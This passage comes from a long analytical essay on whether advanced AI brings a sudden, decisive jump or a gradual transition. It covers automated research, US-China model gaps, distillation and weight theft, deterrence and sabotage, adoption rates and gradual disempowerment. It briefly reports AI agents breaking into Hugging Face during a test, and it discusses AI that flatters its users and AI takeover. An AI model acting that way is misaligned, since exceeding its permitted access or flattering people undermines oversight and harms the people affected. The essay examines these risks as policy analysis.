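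The CRUX paper dates from July 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2. Time horizons are doubling every few months, so its conclusion could already be out of date. But two newer sets of tests had similar results. In November, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. The same month, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work for *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which top its capabilities index.

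These results show a gap but don't show that it is growing. To show that, somebody would have to run the same open-ended test on several generations of models and find that scores rise more slowly than on checkable tasks. Pass-or-fail verdicts can also hide a lot of progress, because reviewers reject both terrible and mediocre AI-written papers.

It also isn't clear how much of AI research is open-ended. Companies can check whether a program runs faster, or whether a model makes fewer errors after the same amount of training, so they can let agents search for thousands of such improvements. It is much harder to check a decision about which research direction should get the next six months of computing power. People could keep making those decisions while AI did everything else.

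How much that would slow things down depends on how much of the work people keep. Thomas Kwa of METR has studied how much research speeds up when AI accelerates only part of the work and the rest is still essential, though his colleagues disagree about the assumptions. If coding took half of researchers' time, even instant coding would at most double their output. By the same reasoning, if people still had to do a tenth of the work at their old speed, automating the rest could make research at most ten times as fast. That limit would prevent the runaway in the model, but a tenfold speedup would still fit ten years of progress into one, which could be enough to make a six-month lead decisive. Kapoor and Narayanan's conclusion requires that people keep a fairly large share of the work, or that chips run short first.

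### Which way past forecasts erred

Past forecasts give some idea of whose expectations to trust. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it, and mostly only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, though slightly. A forecaster who expected what those leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

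Todd acknowledges his own forecasting mistakes. He correctly predicted that the main sources of progress would keep working, but expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September.

Other forecasters did better over a shorter period. Epoch AI found that in a survey about 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the best model scored 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple tasks on a computer, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on Cybench, which tests hacking, where the forecast was 20 percentage points too low. The typical respondent wasn't far off, and the clear errors were underestimates, like the ones Todd found.

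Most of these forecasts concern benchmarks, which Kapoor and Narayanan also expect to keep improving quickly. Forecasts about automated research are more relevant, and their record is mixed. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, well below METR's central estimate of 2. But *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which automated research leads quickly to superintelligence, greatly overestimated progress by Naam's measure. The tasks it implied agents could complete with 80% reliability were more than 110 times as long as the ones agents can manage inside OpenAI or Google. Forecasters have tended to underestimate AI's performance on tests, but some of the boldest may have overestimated how reliably it does ordinary work.

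Longer-range forecasts have moved earlier too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), cites a large survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023. The respondents gave a median of 2116 for when AI would fully automate human labour, which also requires people to put it to use. The answers differ by 69 years depending on the question, so the dates themselves aren't very reliable. Earlier arrival also doesn't imply a jump, since steady progress can reach the same point early.

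### What would settle the question

A direct test would be to time successive doublings of software capability while a company's supply of chips stayed constant. The third doubling would take 3.2 months if r is 1.2 and 7.2 months if r is 0.7, so a year or so of good measurements could distinguish those two values. Distinguishing 1.2 from 1.0 would take longer, because the third doubling times differ by less than a month. No company holds its chips constant, but one that accepted a cap on research computing would come close to running this test.

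Companies could test the chip objection sooner by giving some research teams several times as much AI labour but no extra chips. If those teams made hardly any more progress than the others, chips would be the bottleneck. For open-ended work, reviewers could compare papers by the newest agents with papers by people, without knowing which were which. Kapoor and Narayanan would have to reconsider if reviewers started to accept the agents' papers about as often as people's, or if companies began to follow research plans chosen by AI and got better results.

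Sarma and colleagues call the automation of AI research the most relevant leading indicator of a rapid jump. They suggest that governments reconsider any plan that assumes slow progress once AI has substantially automated more than 50% of AI research. OpenAI's 46% can't be compared directly with that threshold because it counts only tasks of a certain length that researchers chose to delegate. OpenAI's results would be closer to the threshold if the agents also did well at writing inference code and planning experiments.

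Some of the evidence already exists in Anthropic's records and in the unredacted METR report. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see both, and supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal to subpoena the company. Waiting for the pattern to become obvious in public data could take too long. If r is 2, the first three doublings take about nine months, which is two-thirds of the time needed for a thousandfold improvement.

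## Whether a lead would last and bring dominance

Even a sudden jump in ability would make the race decisive only if the leader stayed ahead, turned better AI into military superiority, and did both before its rivals could stop it. People who say "whoever wins AI wins" assume all of this. Whether leads last is the easiest part to check, since several organisations now measure how far China is behind the United States.

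### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months.

Government testers estimate how far a Chinese model lags by comparing its release date with that of the American model closest to it in capability. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that the Beijing company's model was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, and GPT-5.2 had come out the previous December. In April, CAISI had estimated that another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was about eight months behind. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on narrow hacking tasks and found them closer to the frontier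 than Chinese models had been in 2025.

| Chinese model | Test | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability (American test) | about 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Narrow hacking tasks (British test) | 5 |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability (American test) | about 6 |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking (American test) | about 4 |
| GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks (British test) | 4 |

In July the gap briefly seemed to vanish when Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Later reports were more cautious. Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, puts the gap at 3 to 12 months. Ahmed (2026) warned on 27 November,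 in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that it could reach nine months as export controls and a crackdown on copying took effect. Six months is a reasonable central estimate, but the actual gap could be considerably smaller or larger.

Part of the spread comes from how people measure the lag. scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that companies release models only every few weeks or months, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. Suppose American models score 60 in January and 70 in May, and a Chinese model scores 65 in July. The lag is six months if you measure from the January model, two if you measure from the May model, and four if you draw a line between them, which reaches 65 in March. These comparisons also leave out unreleased models. If American companies are holding back stronger models than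 Chinese companies are, the real lead is larger.

### Whether leads erode

Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments are giving up safety rules for a lead that won't last. Abiri calls this bargain the "Regulation Sacrifice". On Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models answered better, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3, and the gap on a mathematics test fell from 24.3 to 1.6. The gaps narrowed even though America had about ten times as much computing power and nearly twelve times as much private investment in AI.

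The 2026 figures are less dramatic. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence measured a gap of 6% in June 2026, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous 12 months. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a new low of about 3%. Although these percentages come from different tests than Abiri's and so don't show that the gap reopened after February 2025, they do show that nobody could have predicted the next year's gap from his figures.

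Some of his tests were also becoming too easy to show a difference, because the gap disappears when both countries' models get nearly everything right. CAISI's results have the same problem. On one set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. But CAISI also has a private test, which developers can't train on, in which models rewrite programs in a different programming language. On that test, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, GPT-5.5 scored 78%, and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 80.1%.

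Abiri's broader claim that advantages last for months rather than decades holds up well if it means that China soon matches any particular American model. But America has stayed ahead for the whole period, because its companies already had newer models each time China matched an older one. Such a lead is a modest advantage in an ordinary market, but it could be enough in a decisive race, where the leader only has to be ahead at the right moment.

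### How the gap closes

Developers who are behind can catch up by reading what the leader publishes. Abiri points out that developers openly released about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models of 2023, and that researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs. Better methods also make it cheaper to repeat earlier work. The price of running a model of a given ability fell about 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024.

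Another way is distillation, or training on a rival's outputs. Michael Kratsios, the US science adviser, has accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes distillation, chip smuggling and the remote use of foreign hardware as parts of a Chinese effort to make up for a large and growing shortage of computing power. American officials say DeepSeek trained V4 on smuggled Nvidia chips, and CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* notes that the company didn't mention in its technical report which chips it used.

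The accusers have an obvious interest in the matter, but a joint British and American test of Kimi K3 gives them some support. In ExploitBench, models try to turn 41 known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The leading American models averaged 76.2% and Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, although it had roughly matched them on many general tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the gap arose because Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, which would leave few answers about hacking for anyone training on Claude's output. Moonshot may also simply have put less work into hacking.

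If that explanation is right, a leader has a good deal of control over how fast others catch up. A company that kept its best model for its own research would leave rivals with no answers to train on, and it could also stop publishing. It would lose sales, but it might accept that if it expected to win a decisive race.

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all of its abilities at once, including those the company never sold. On a five-level security scale, the top level means being able to keep out the most determined state hackers. *Against racing to AGI* puts AI companies at level two or three and says they can't reach four or five in a few months. A thief would still need skilled engineers and enough chips to use the model, and Parrack puts America's AI computing power at about nine times China's. But a stolen model would wipe out a lead in quality, even if the thief could run far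 fewer copies.

Abiri doubts that export controls will preserve the lead, because Chinese developers have responded to them by getting more out of worse chips. David Feith, in an article on the Hudson Institute's website, expects that they will. He puts Nvidia's leading chips at five to eight times the power of Huawei's best, and says the ratio could reach 17 by 2027. Smuggling is some evidence for Feith's view, since nobody would take the trouble if Chinese chips were good enough. But America has had a large advantage in chips for years, and that advantage has produced a lead of only months.

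### From better models to better armies

*Against racing to AGI*, by Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, points out that having the best AI may not be enough to dominate a rival who is only slightly behind. For example, if AI advances through a series of levels, an army with level-30 AI might crush one with level-15 AI, but not one with level-29 AI.

An American superintelligence would face Chinese forces with AI about as good as America's had been six months earlier, rather than today's armed forces, as people usually imagine. China could use that AI to find holes in its own networks, design countermeasures and work out what the Americans were likely to try.

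A country with a lead in AI would also have to build the weapons. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. AI can speed up weapon design, but progress in robotics has been slower, so production may not speed up nearly as much. Suppose a new weapon takes two years to go from a finished design to mass production. A country that finishes its design six months before its rival would still wait two years for the weapon, and the rival's version would start to arrive six months after its own. During those six months, the country would have an advantage in that one weapon, but the rival would still have everything it had before.

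Armies are also slow to deploy existing AI. According to Huxiu's account of the CNAS report, leading Chinese models can support intelligence analysis and operational planning, but their energy use and slow responses have kept them from being widely used.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the race with a payoff table that first gives a country 4 for racing alone, 3 if neither side races, 1 if both race and 0 for holding back alone. Because winning may not bring dominance, they then cut the payoff for racing alone to 3 and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But on those numbers racing is still never worse than holding back, since both give 3 if the rival holds back, and racing gives 1 rather than 0 if the rival races. Their case against racing therefore depends on their further arguments that cooperation brings other gains and that restraint by one side may make the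 other less likely to race.

### What it would take to overcome nuclear deterrence

A nuclear-armed country deters attack with weapons that would survive a first strike. To avoid retaliation, an attacker would have to find and destroy almost all of them, keep launch orders from reaching the rest, and shoot down any that were launched anyway.

Submarines are hard to find because seawater blocks light and radar, and launchers on trucks can move between satellite photographs. The 1991 Gulf War, which Aschenbrenner uses to show what better technology can do, also showed how hard mobile launchers are to destroy. Coalition aircraft hunted Iraq's mobile Scud launchers for weeks, and a survey that the US Air Force commissioned afterward found no indisputable proof that they had destroyed even one. Sensors have improved greatly since then, and AI could combine their data much faster than human analysts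 can. But the attacker would still have to know where nearly every launcher was at the same moment.

Disabling the command system is the most tempting shortcut for an attacker, who then wouldn't need to find every weapon. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that swarms of autonomous weapons might knock out command posts very quickly. But governments have long prepared for losing their command posts. British missile submarines, for example, carry sealed letters from the prime minister that tell their captains what to do if the government has been destroyed.

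An example with invented numbers shows how demanding the whole task is. Suppose a country has 300 warheads and the attacker destroys 95% of them before launch, leaving 15. The attacker blocks launch orders to half of those, and its missile defences stop 90% of the warheads that are launched, so on average 0.75 would get through. If each warhead's fate were independent of the others, the chance of at least one explosion would be about 53%. To reduce that to 1%, the missile defences would have to stop about 99.9% of launched warheads. Real failures would come in clusters, because a single missed submarine can carry a dozen or more missiles. This clustering makes a failure less likely but much worse.

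The defender can also adapt. A country that saw its submarines becoming easier to track could build more launchers and decoys, which is slow but doesn't require superintelligence. It might also prepare its missiles to launch at the first sign of attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that the mere impression that a rival has new abilities could be enough to cause this. The result might be an accidental nuclear war long before the leading country had the ability to win one.

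### Deterrence by sabotage

A rival that expects to lose its deterrent can act before that happens. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI, propose that governments use this threat to keep one another in check. They call the arrangement mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If any country tried to build a superintelligence for itself, others would derail the project. They might begin with covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. No government would try, because each would expect this response.

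The proposal requires no treaty or trust, since each government would be acting in its own interest, and wrecking a project costs far less than winning a race. It would also buy time for safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take it seriously for these reasons, but they have several doubts.

The threat of sabotage works best against large data centres. Algorithms and chips would keep improving because that work doesn't depend on any one site, and eventually a developer might train a dangerous model on computers scattered across many places. They therefore expect sabotage to delay superintelligence, perhaps for years, but not to prevent it.

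It could also become more dangerous with time. Companies will improve their security, partly by using AI to find and fix flaws. Hackers may then be unable to do enough damage, leaving missiles as the only credible threat. Few cyberattacks have had a very large effect, even in wars involving countries with excellent hackers. A government might also bomb the wrong data centre, or bomb the right one because it misjudged how close the project was to success.

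Nuclear deterrence has a clear line, the use of a bomb, but it is less clear when an ordinary AI project becomes a bid for dominance. For deterrence to work with AI, both sides would have to roughly agree on where the line was and believe that the other would act on it. A government that thinks AI is a normal technology, for instance, wouldn't take the threat seriously and might cross the line without noticing. Accidents are a danger even when leaders agree. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, when both leaders wanted to avoid a war, an American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace by mistake.

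None of this makes MAIM clearly worse than an open race, which carries its own risk of a pre-emptive war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say they can't tell which is more likely to end in nuclear escalation. A state may also prefer theft to sabotage, because a spy who can get into a data centre's systems to wreck a model can also copy it, and copying keeps the spy's own country in the race.

### How a leader might still win

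Racers can answer that all of this describes slow progress, and that if progress sped up, China could stay as many months behind as it is now and still fall much further behind in ability. AISI estimated in February 2026 that the length of hacking tasks that models can do with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have beaten that trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, a rival four months behind can handle tasks a little over half as long as the leader's. If faster AI research cut the doubling time to one month, a rival four months behind could handle tasks only one-sixteenth as long. However fast the leader is moving, a rival still needs time to collect a model's answers, train on them and test the result.

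This is a good reply to Abiri, whose evidence comes from years when the frontier moved more slowly. The reply is weaker against theft, which takes little time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the leader gains a decisive advantage only if some person or group still controls the AI, which is less likely the faster the jump is.

Supporters of racing can also argue that hacking needs no factories. In an afternoon, a company can copy a model that is good at hacking onto every chip it owns, and the target could be a power grid, a bank or a rival's AI laboratory. The 2026 tests provide evidence for both sides on this point.

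These results support the case for racing because a lead of months sometimes let the leading models do things the others couldn't do at all. In the joint test, the leading American models gained full control of the target in 20 of the 41 ExploitBench tasks, while Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 never did. The testers also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 computers, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. The leading American models completed 28.5 steps on average, compared with 17 for Kimi K3 and 11 for GLM-5.2. The best American model finished the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. American companies have since released stronger models.

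But Kimi K3 also finished it in one of ten attempts, and Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model. AISI and CAISI both put GLM-5.2's hacking only about four months behind, which suggests that the gap is small on routine tasks and large on the hardest ones. The simulated network also had no defenders, unlike a real rival's. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face used open-weight models, which anyone can download, to help fend off an attack by OpenAI's agents. By Epoch AI's measure, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed ones on average since January. A defender with slightly older AI therefore coped, though this was only one attack, and the agents weren't trying to do as much damage as possible.

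Economic power might also bring dominance without new weapons, if the leader's economy grew so fast that other countries came to depend on it. That would take years, and an economic lead has never been enough to dominate a nuclear power. America's economy is hundreds of times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States still can't make North Korea disarm. Having the best model doesn't guarantee having the most customers either. According to the CNAS report, some Chinese models cost as little as one-seventeenth the price of comparable American ones. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), from the congressional commission that once recommended a Manhattan Project for AGI, describes American laboratories as betting on frontier models while China concentrates on open models and rapid deployment. If economic dependence decides the contest, China may have chosen the better strategy.

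The strongest case for racing may be that the leader could decide who builds superintelligence while its rivals kept their nuclear weapons and independence. A country with far better hackers could keep sabotaging its rivals' AI projects, as every country would under MAIM, but its rivals couldn't do the same to it. It wouldn't need to find their nuclear-armed submarines first, because few governments would start a nuclear war over ruined training runs.

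But that would last only if the sabotage worked every time. Around 2010 the Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to America and Israel, wrecked roughly a thousand of Iran's uranium-enrichment centrifuges. Iran replaced them and went on to install many more. A rival could also move its research to offline computers, steal the leader's model, or respond to the hacking by firing missiles at the leader's data centres.

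## Whether slow adoption leaves time to correct mistakes

People who hold the gradual view argue that if AI's effects spread over decades, society will have time to notice and fix mistakes. Surveys can measure how fast AI is spreading. It is harder to know whether people could fix the mistakes, because some harms can happen before AI is widely adopted, and even a slow change can remove the means of reversing it.

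In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI would be harder to regulate if it spread too quickly for regulators to act in time. They had so far seen no such rapid adoption in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences.

### How fast AI is spreading

The number of users is a poor guide to how much has changed because of AI, since someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe counts as much as an accountant who works with it all day. AI seems to be spreading fastest by this measure. OpenAI alone reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026.

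Firms have moved more slowly. The US Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17% to 20% of American businesses were using AI from December 2025 to early May 2026, and that 20% to 23% expected to use it within six months. *Dror Poleg’s Data Dashboard* follows the same survey to 9 August, when about a fifth of the smallest firms and more than a third of the largest were using AI.

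Around the start of 2026, three measures of AI adoption at work gave very different results. The figures for firms come from *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a Census Bureau working paper, and the figure for individuals from Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*.

| What the survey counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that use AI in any business function | 18% |
| The same firms, weighted by how many people they employ | 32% |
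| Individuals who say they use generative AI for work | about 41% |

Weighting by employment raises the figure because large firms use AI more. The result means that a third of workers are at firms that use AI, not that a third use it themselves. A bank with 50,000 staff counts in full even if only one department uses it. The figure for individuals is probably higher still because many people use chatbots at work even though their employer hasn't adopted AI.

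The growth rate of AI adoption is easy to exaggerate. At the beginning of 2025, about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use in June matched those plans, according to a Federal Reserve note (2026). But until November 2025, the survey asked only about AI in "producing goods or services". It now asks about any business function, so much of the apparent jump from 9% to 18% may come from the new question. Allen reports that, under the old wording, the share of firms using AI rose by 68% in the year to September 2025.

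In the working paper's survey, firms expected adoption to rise from 18% to 22% in six months. If it kept rising at that rate, half of American firms would be using AI by about the start of 2030. But using AI somewhere in a business is much easier than rebuilding the business around it, and rebuilding is what took factories so long with electricity.

Estimates of how much people use AI give more support to the gradual view. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 study which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours. The study estimated that this raised labour productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Both ends of that range imply a 25% gain per hour of AI use, so at the same rate, using AI for a tenth of all working hours would raise productivity by 2.5%. Narayanan and Kapoor found substantial job losses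 in only a few occupations, such as copywriting and translation. These findings date from 2025 or earlier and probably understate AI's effects today, because it has improved so much since then.

### What AI could do if people used it

AI abilities have grown much faster than adoption. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents freelance projects that clients had paid professionals to do, and counted how often the agents' work was at least as good. In October 2025 the best agent managed this on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3%, while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

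The best score therefore rose more than sixteenfold in 13 months, while the share of firms using AI seems to have risen by only a few percentage points. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that abilities will run ahead of use. But it also means that firms still pay people for a growing amount of work that AI could do. Firms could switch to AI soonest for freelance work, because a client who already sends projects to strangers over the internet can send the same brief to an AI without reorganising anything. With the best score at 41%, though, the client would still have to check which results were good enough.

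### Harms that don't wait for adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to weed out dangerous systems. They imagine a robot whose owner tells it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything important.

That works for systems that customers choose and can watch. But developers use their newest models on their own research before any customer has them, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during a test. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, argues in his July 2026 essay *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* that AI has more opportunities to fail silently in closed settings, such as laboratories and security agencies, than in a product with millions of users. This is one reason he wants companies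 to keep releasing their best models widely, with strong monitoring. If he is right, slow public adoption could add to the danger when the developer is using the model heavily, because fewer outsiders could notice a problem.

Misuse doesn't require wide adoption, since one attacker is enough. Suppose AI finds a flaw in software that 5,000 hospitals use, and 90% of them install the fix within a week. A criminal group with the same AI can still attack the other 500. Slow adoption makes this worse, because attackers may take up AI sooner than the many hospitals and city governments that can't afford full-time security staff.

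Barak still expects AI to eventually help defenders more than attackers in cybersecurity, since even a small charity could have AI agents watching its network and installing updates around the clock. But the charity has to adopt them first. He is less sure who will have the advantage with biological weapons, and sees restrictions on what models will answer as a way to gain time to develop better defences.

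### Noticing a mistake and being able to fix it

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, argued in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology* that people can easily change a technology while it is new, but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it is so widespread that changing it is slow and expensive. This problem, now called Collingridge's dilemma, limits how much anyone gains by waiting, because the value of keeping options open depends on being able to use what you learn.

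Testing before release can miss serious flaws. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from the hospital software company Epic that was meant to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but its predictions relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. In hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms, though a hospital that discovered this could stop using it.

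People can sometimes correct a technology well after it has spread. In the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. Automated high-speed trading probably played a part. Exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades, and within weeks regulators approved new circuit breakers, which halt trading in a share if its price moves too far too fast. It helped that the damage was obvious within minutes, that regulators already had authority over the exchanges, and that the fix didn't require rebuilding the stock market.

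Car safety took much longer to address. Americans were buying cars in large numbers by the 1910s, but for decades few people considered safety the manufacturer's responsibility. Congress did not pass a law requiring federal safety standards until 1966, when about 50,000 people a year were dying on American roads. The death rate per mile has since fallen by about three-quarters. Congress had plenty of time to act sooner, but each crash looked like a driver's mistake, so more time didn't make the problem with the cars any clearer.

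Barak points out that governments took drastic measures within weeks of COVID-19's arrival but have responded sluggishly to climate change. If AI's harms turn out to be gradual, scattered and politically contested, a slow transition may give governments many more years to respond without leading them to do much more. This seriously weakens the argument that slow effects make mistakes correctable, because slowness also makes a response less urgent.

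Narayanan and Kapoor write that laws would lag behind technology even if AI spread no faster than it does now, which is one reason they recommend resilience. So they don't think time alone will solve the problem, though people who cite them to argue against new rules sometimes sound as if it would.

A company can withdraw an AI model faster than a carmaker can recall its cars. In mid-2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and within hours the company had disabled both models for every customer, according to Noema's *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*. But withdrawing a model becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on it. A hospital that had let AI take over its scheduling and record-keeping might not be able to function without it. And nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded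 it.

Collingridge's dilemma is harder if AI improves quickly. Amodei once argued that governments should pass transparency laws first and use the evidence to write stricter rules later, because a badly designed law is hard to undo. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* objects that he also expected powerful AI within one or two years, which would leave little time to write the stricter rules. By November he was proposing compulsory testing. People who expect change to take decades have more reason to gather evidence first, provided they do gather it and someone can still act on it.

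### How people could lose control slowly

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and colleagues, argues that people might gradually lose that ability to act, even if no AI ever tried to seize power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Institutions serve people partly because they need them. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers.
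2. AI becomes a cheaper or better substitute in one role after another, including making decisions, creating art and keeping people company.
3. Companies and governments that hold back from using it fall behind those that don't, so even reluctant ones replace people.
4. Institutions that need people less have less reason to listen to them. A strike, for example, achieves nothing if machines do the work.
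5. Losses in one area lead to losses in others. Companies run mostly by AI might lobby for laws that suit them, while films and news made by AI persuade people that handing over more decisions is sensible.
6. Eventually people no longer have any practical way to reverse the process.

Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, said in an interview with Wiblin that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He thinks liberal democracy emerged around the time of the Industrial Revolution because countries that educated their citizens and gave them political power built better armies and richer economies. If AI can do the fighting and the producing, governments lose that reason to treat people well.

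*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, makes the usual comparison between a government funded by taxes on AI and one funded by oil, which doesn't depend much on its citizens' work. It claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is false for Saudi Arabia and Oman. Those two countries better illustrate what Kulveit and colleagues fear, since their citizens are mostly comfortable but have little say in how they are governed. Norway also became rich from oil but remained a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. The order seems to matter, which supports the paper's view that legislators should pass such a tax before governments lose the incentive to do so.

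*The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* points out that "gradual" here means slower than a sudden takeover, and that the process might still take only a few years.

### What the critics say

Tom Davidson of Forethought accepts much of this but doubts that everyone would lose power. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, he argues that when wages disappear, the income goes to the people who own capital. If AIs did earn money of their own, governments could tax it at more than 50%. The few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the most powerful countries could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and agree to prevent it. He guesses that an extreme concentration of power and a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI are each about ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though developers have solved alignment.

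This is a good reply to the claim that all of humanity would lose control. As Davidson recognises, it is much less reassuring for most people, because a small number of owners and officials would still be in charge. Shares also protect their owners only while a government enforces property rights, and these governments would need their citizens less than today's do. People with no savings could lose all influence to a few hundred billionaires as permanently as they could to machines.

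Davidson also reasons from the gradual view that most work on a slow loss of influence can wait, because people will understand the problem much better once it begins and will have powerful AI to help them respond. He thinks work on coups and AI takeover is needed now, because these may be impossible to stop by the time anyone sees them. Waiting is sensible only if people notice their loss of influence while they can still force a change. In his own attempt to make the threat more convincing, Davidson describes how they might fail to notice. He imagines many competing companies selling AI that flatters its users, who come to prefer it to AI that warns them about what they are losing.

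Other critics expect more resistance. *How to Count AIs* (2026) argues that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. The right to vote could survive, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt it would still have much effect. Formal power can last long after real power is gone. British officials, for example, still collect taxes in the name of a king who has no say in how the government spends them. But English kings noticed they were losing power, and it took a civil war, an execution and a revolution to take it from them.

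Jedlička (2026) makes this objection in general terms in *Why do we need social singularity?* He thinks stories of gradual decline include every process that makes things worse and leave out the ones that would counteract the decline, such as protests, political movements and changes in what people will accept. People also react to what they expect to happen, as when customers who believe a bank is failing withdraw their money and cause it to fail. Jedlička therefore thinks expecting very powerful AI could cause a sudden break in society, which he calls a "social singularity", before the AI arrives.

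That is a strong objection to the idea of a steady decline that nobody resists. It is a weaker reason to expect that people will correct the mistakes, since a backlash can produce a ban on useful medical AI as easily as a sensible law. Similarly, Barak thinks voters in a democracy wouldn't tolerate a permanent underclass, but that governments will respond better to inequality if they plan ahead than if they wait for a backlash.

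### A decisive transition without a race

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a permanent loss of influence as one that people have no realistic way to reverse. Depending on AI doesn't by itself meet that definition. People already depend on power companies and civil servants, but they can change the rules those companies and officials follow. Similarly, a city that lets AI run its buses could still recover control if its council can cancel the contract and hire drivers. Recovery would be much harder if no drivers were left, the council relied on the same AI for advice, and voters had only that AI to tell them how well the buses ran.

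A transition could therefore be decisive even if nobody wins a race and each decision along the way is reasonable. Narayanan and Kapoor think such a permanent outcome is unlikely, but they regard the harms that might lead to it as extremely serious.

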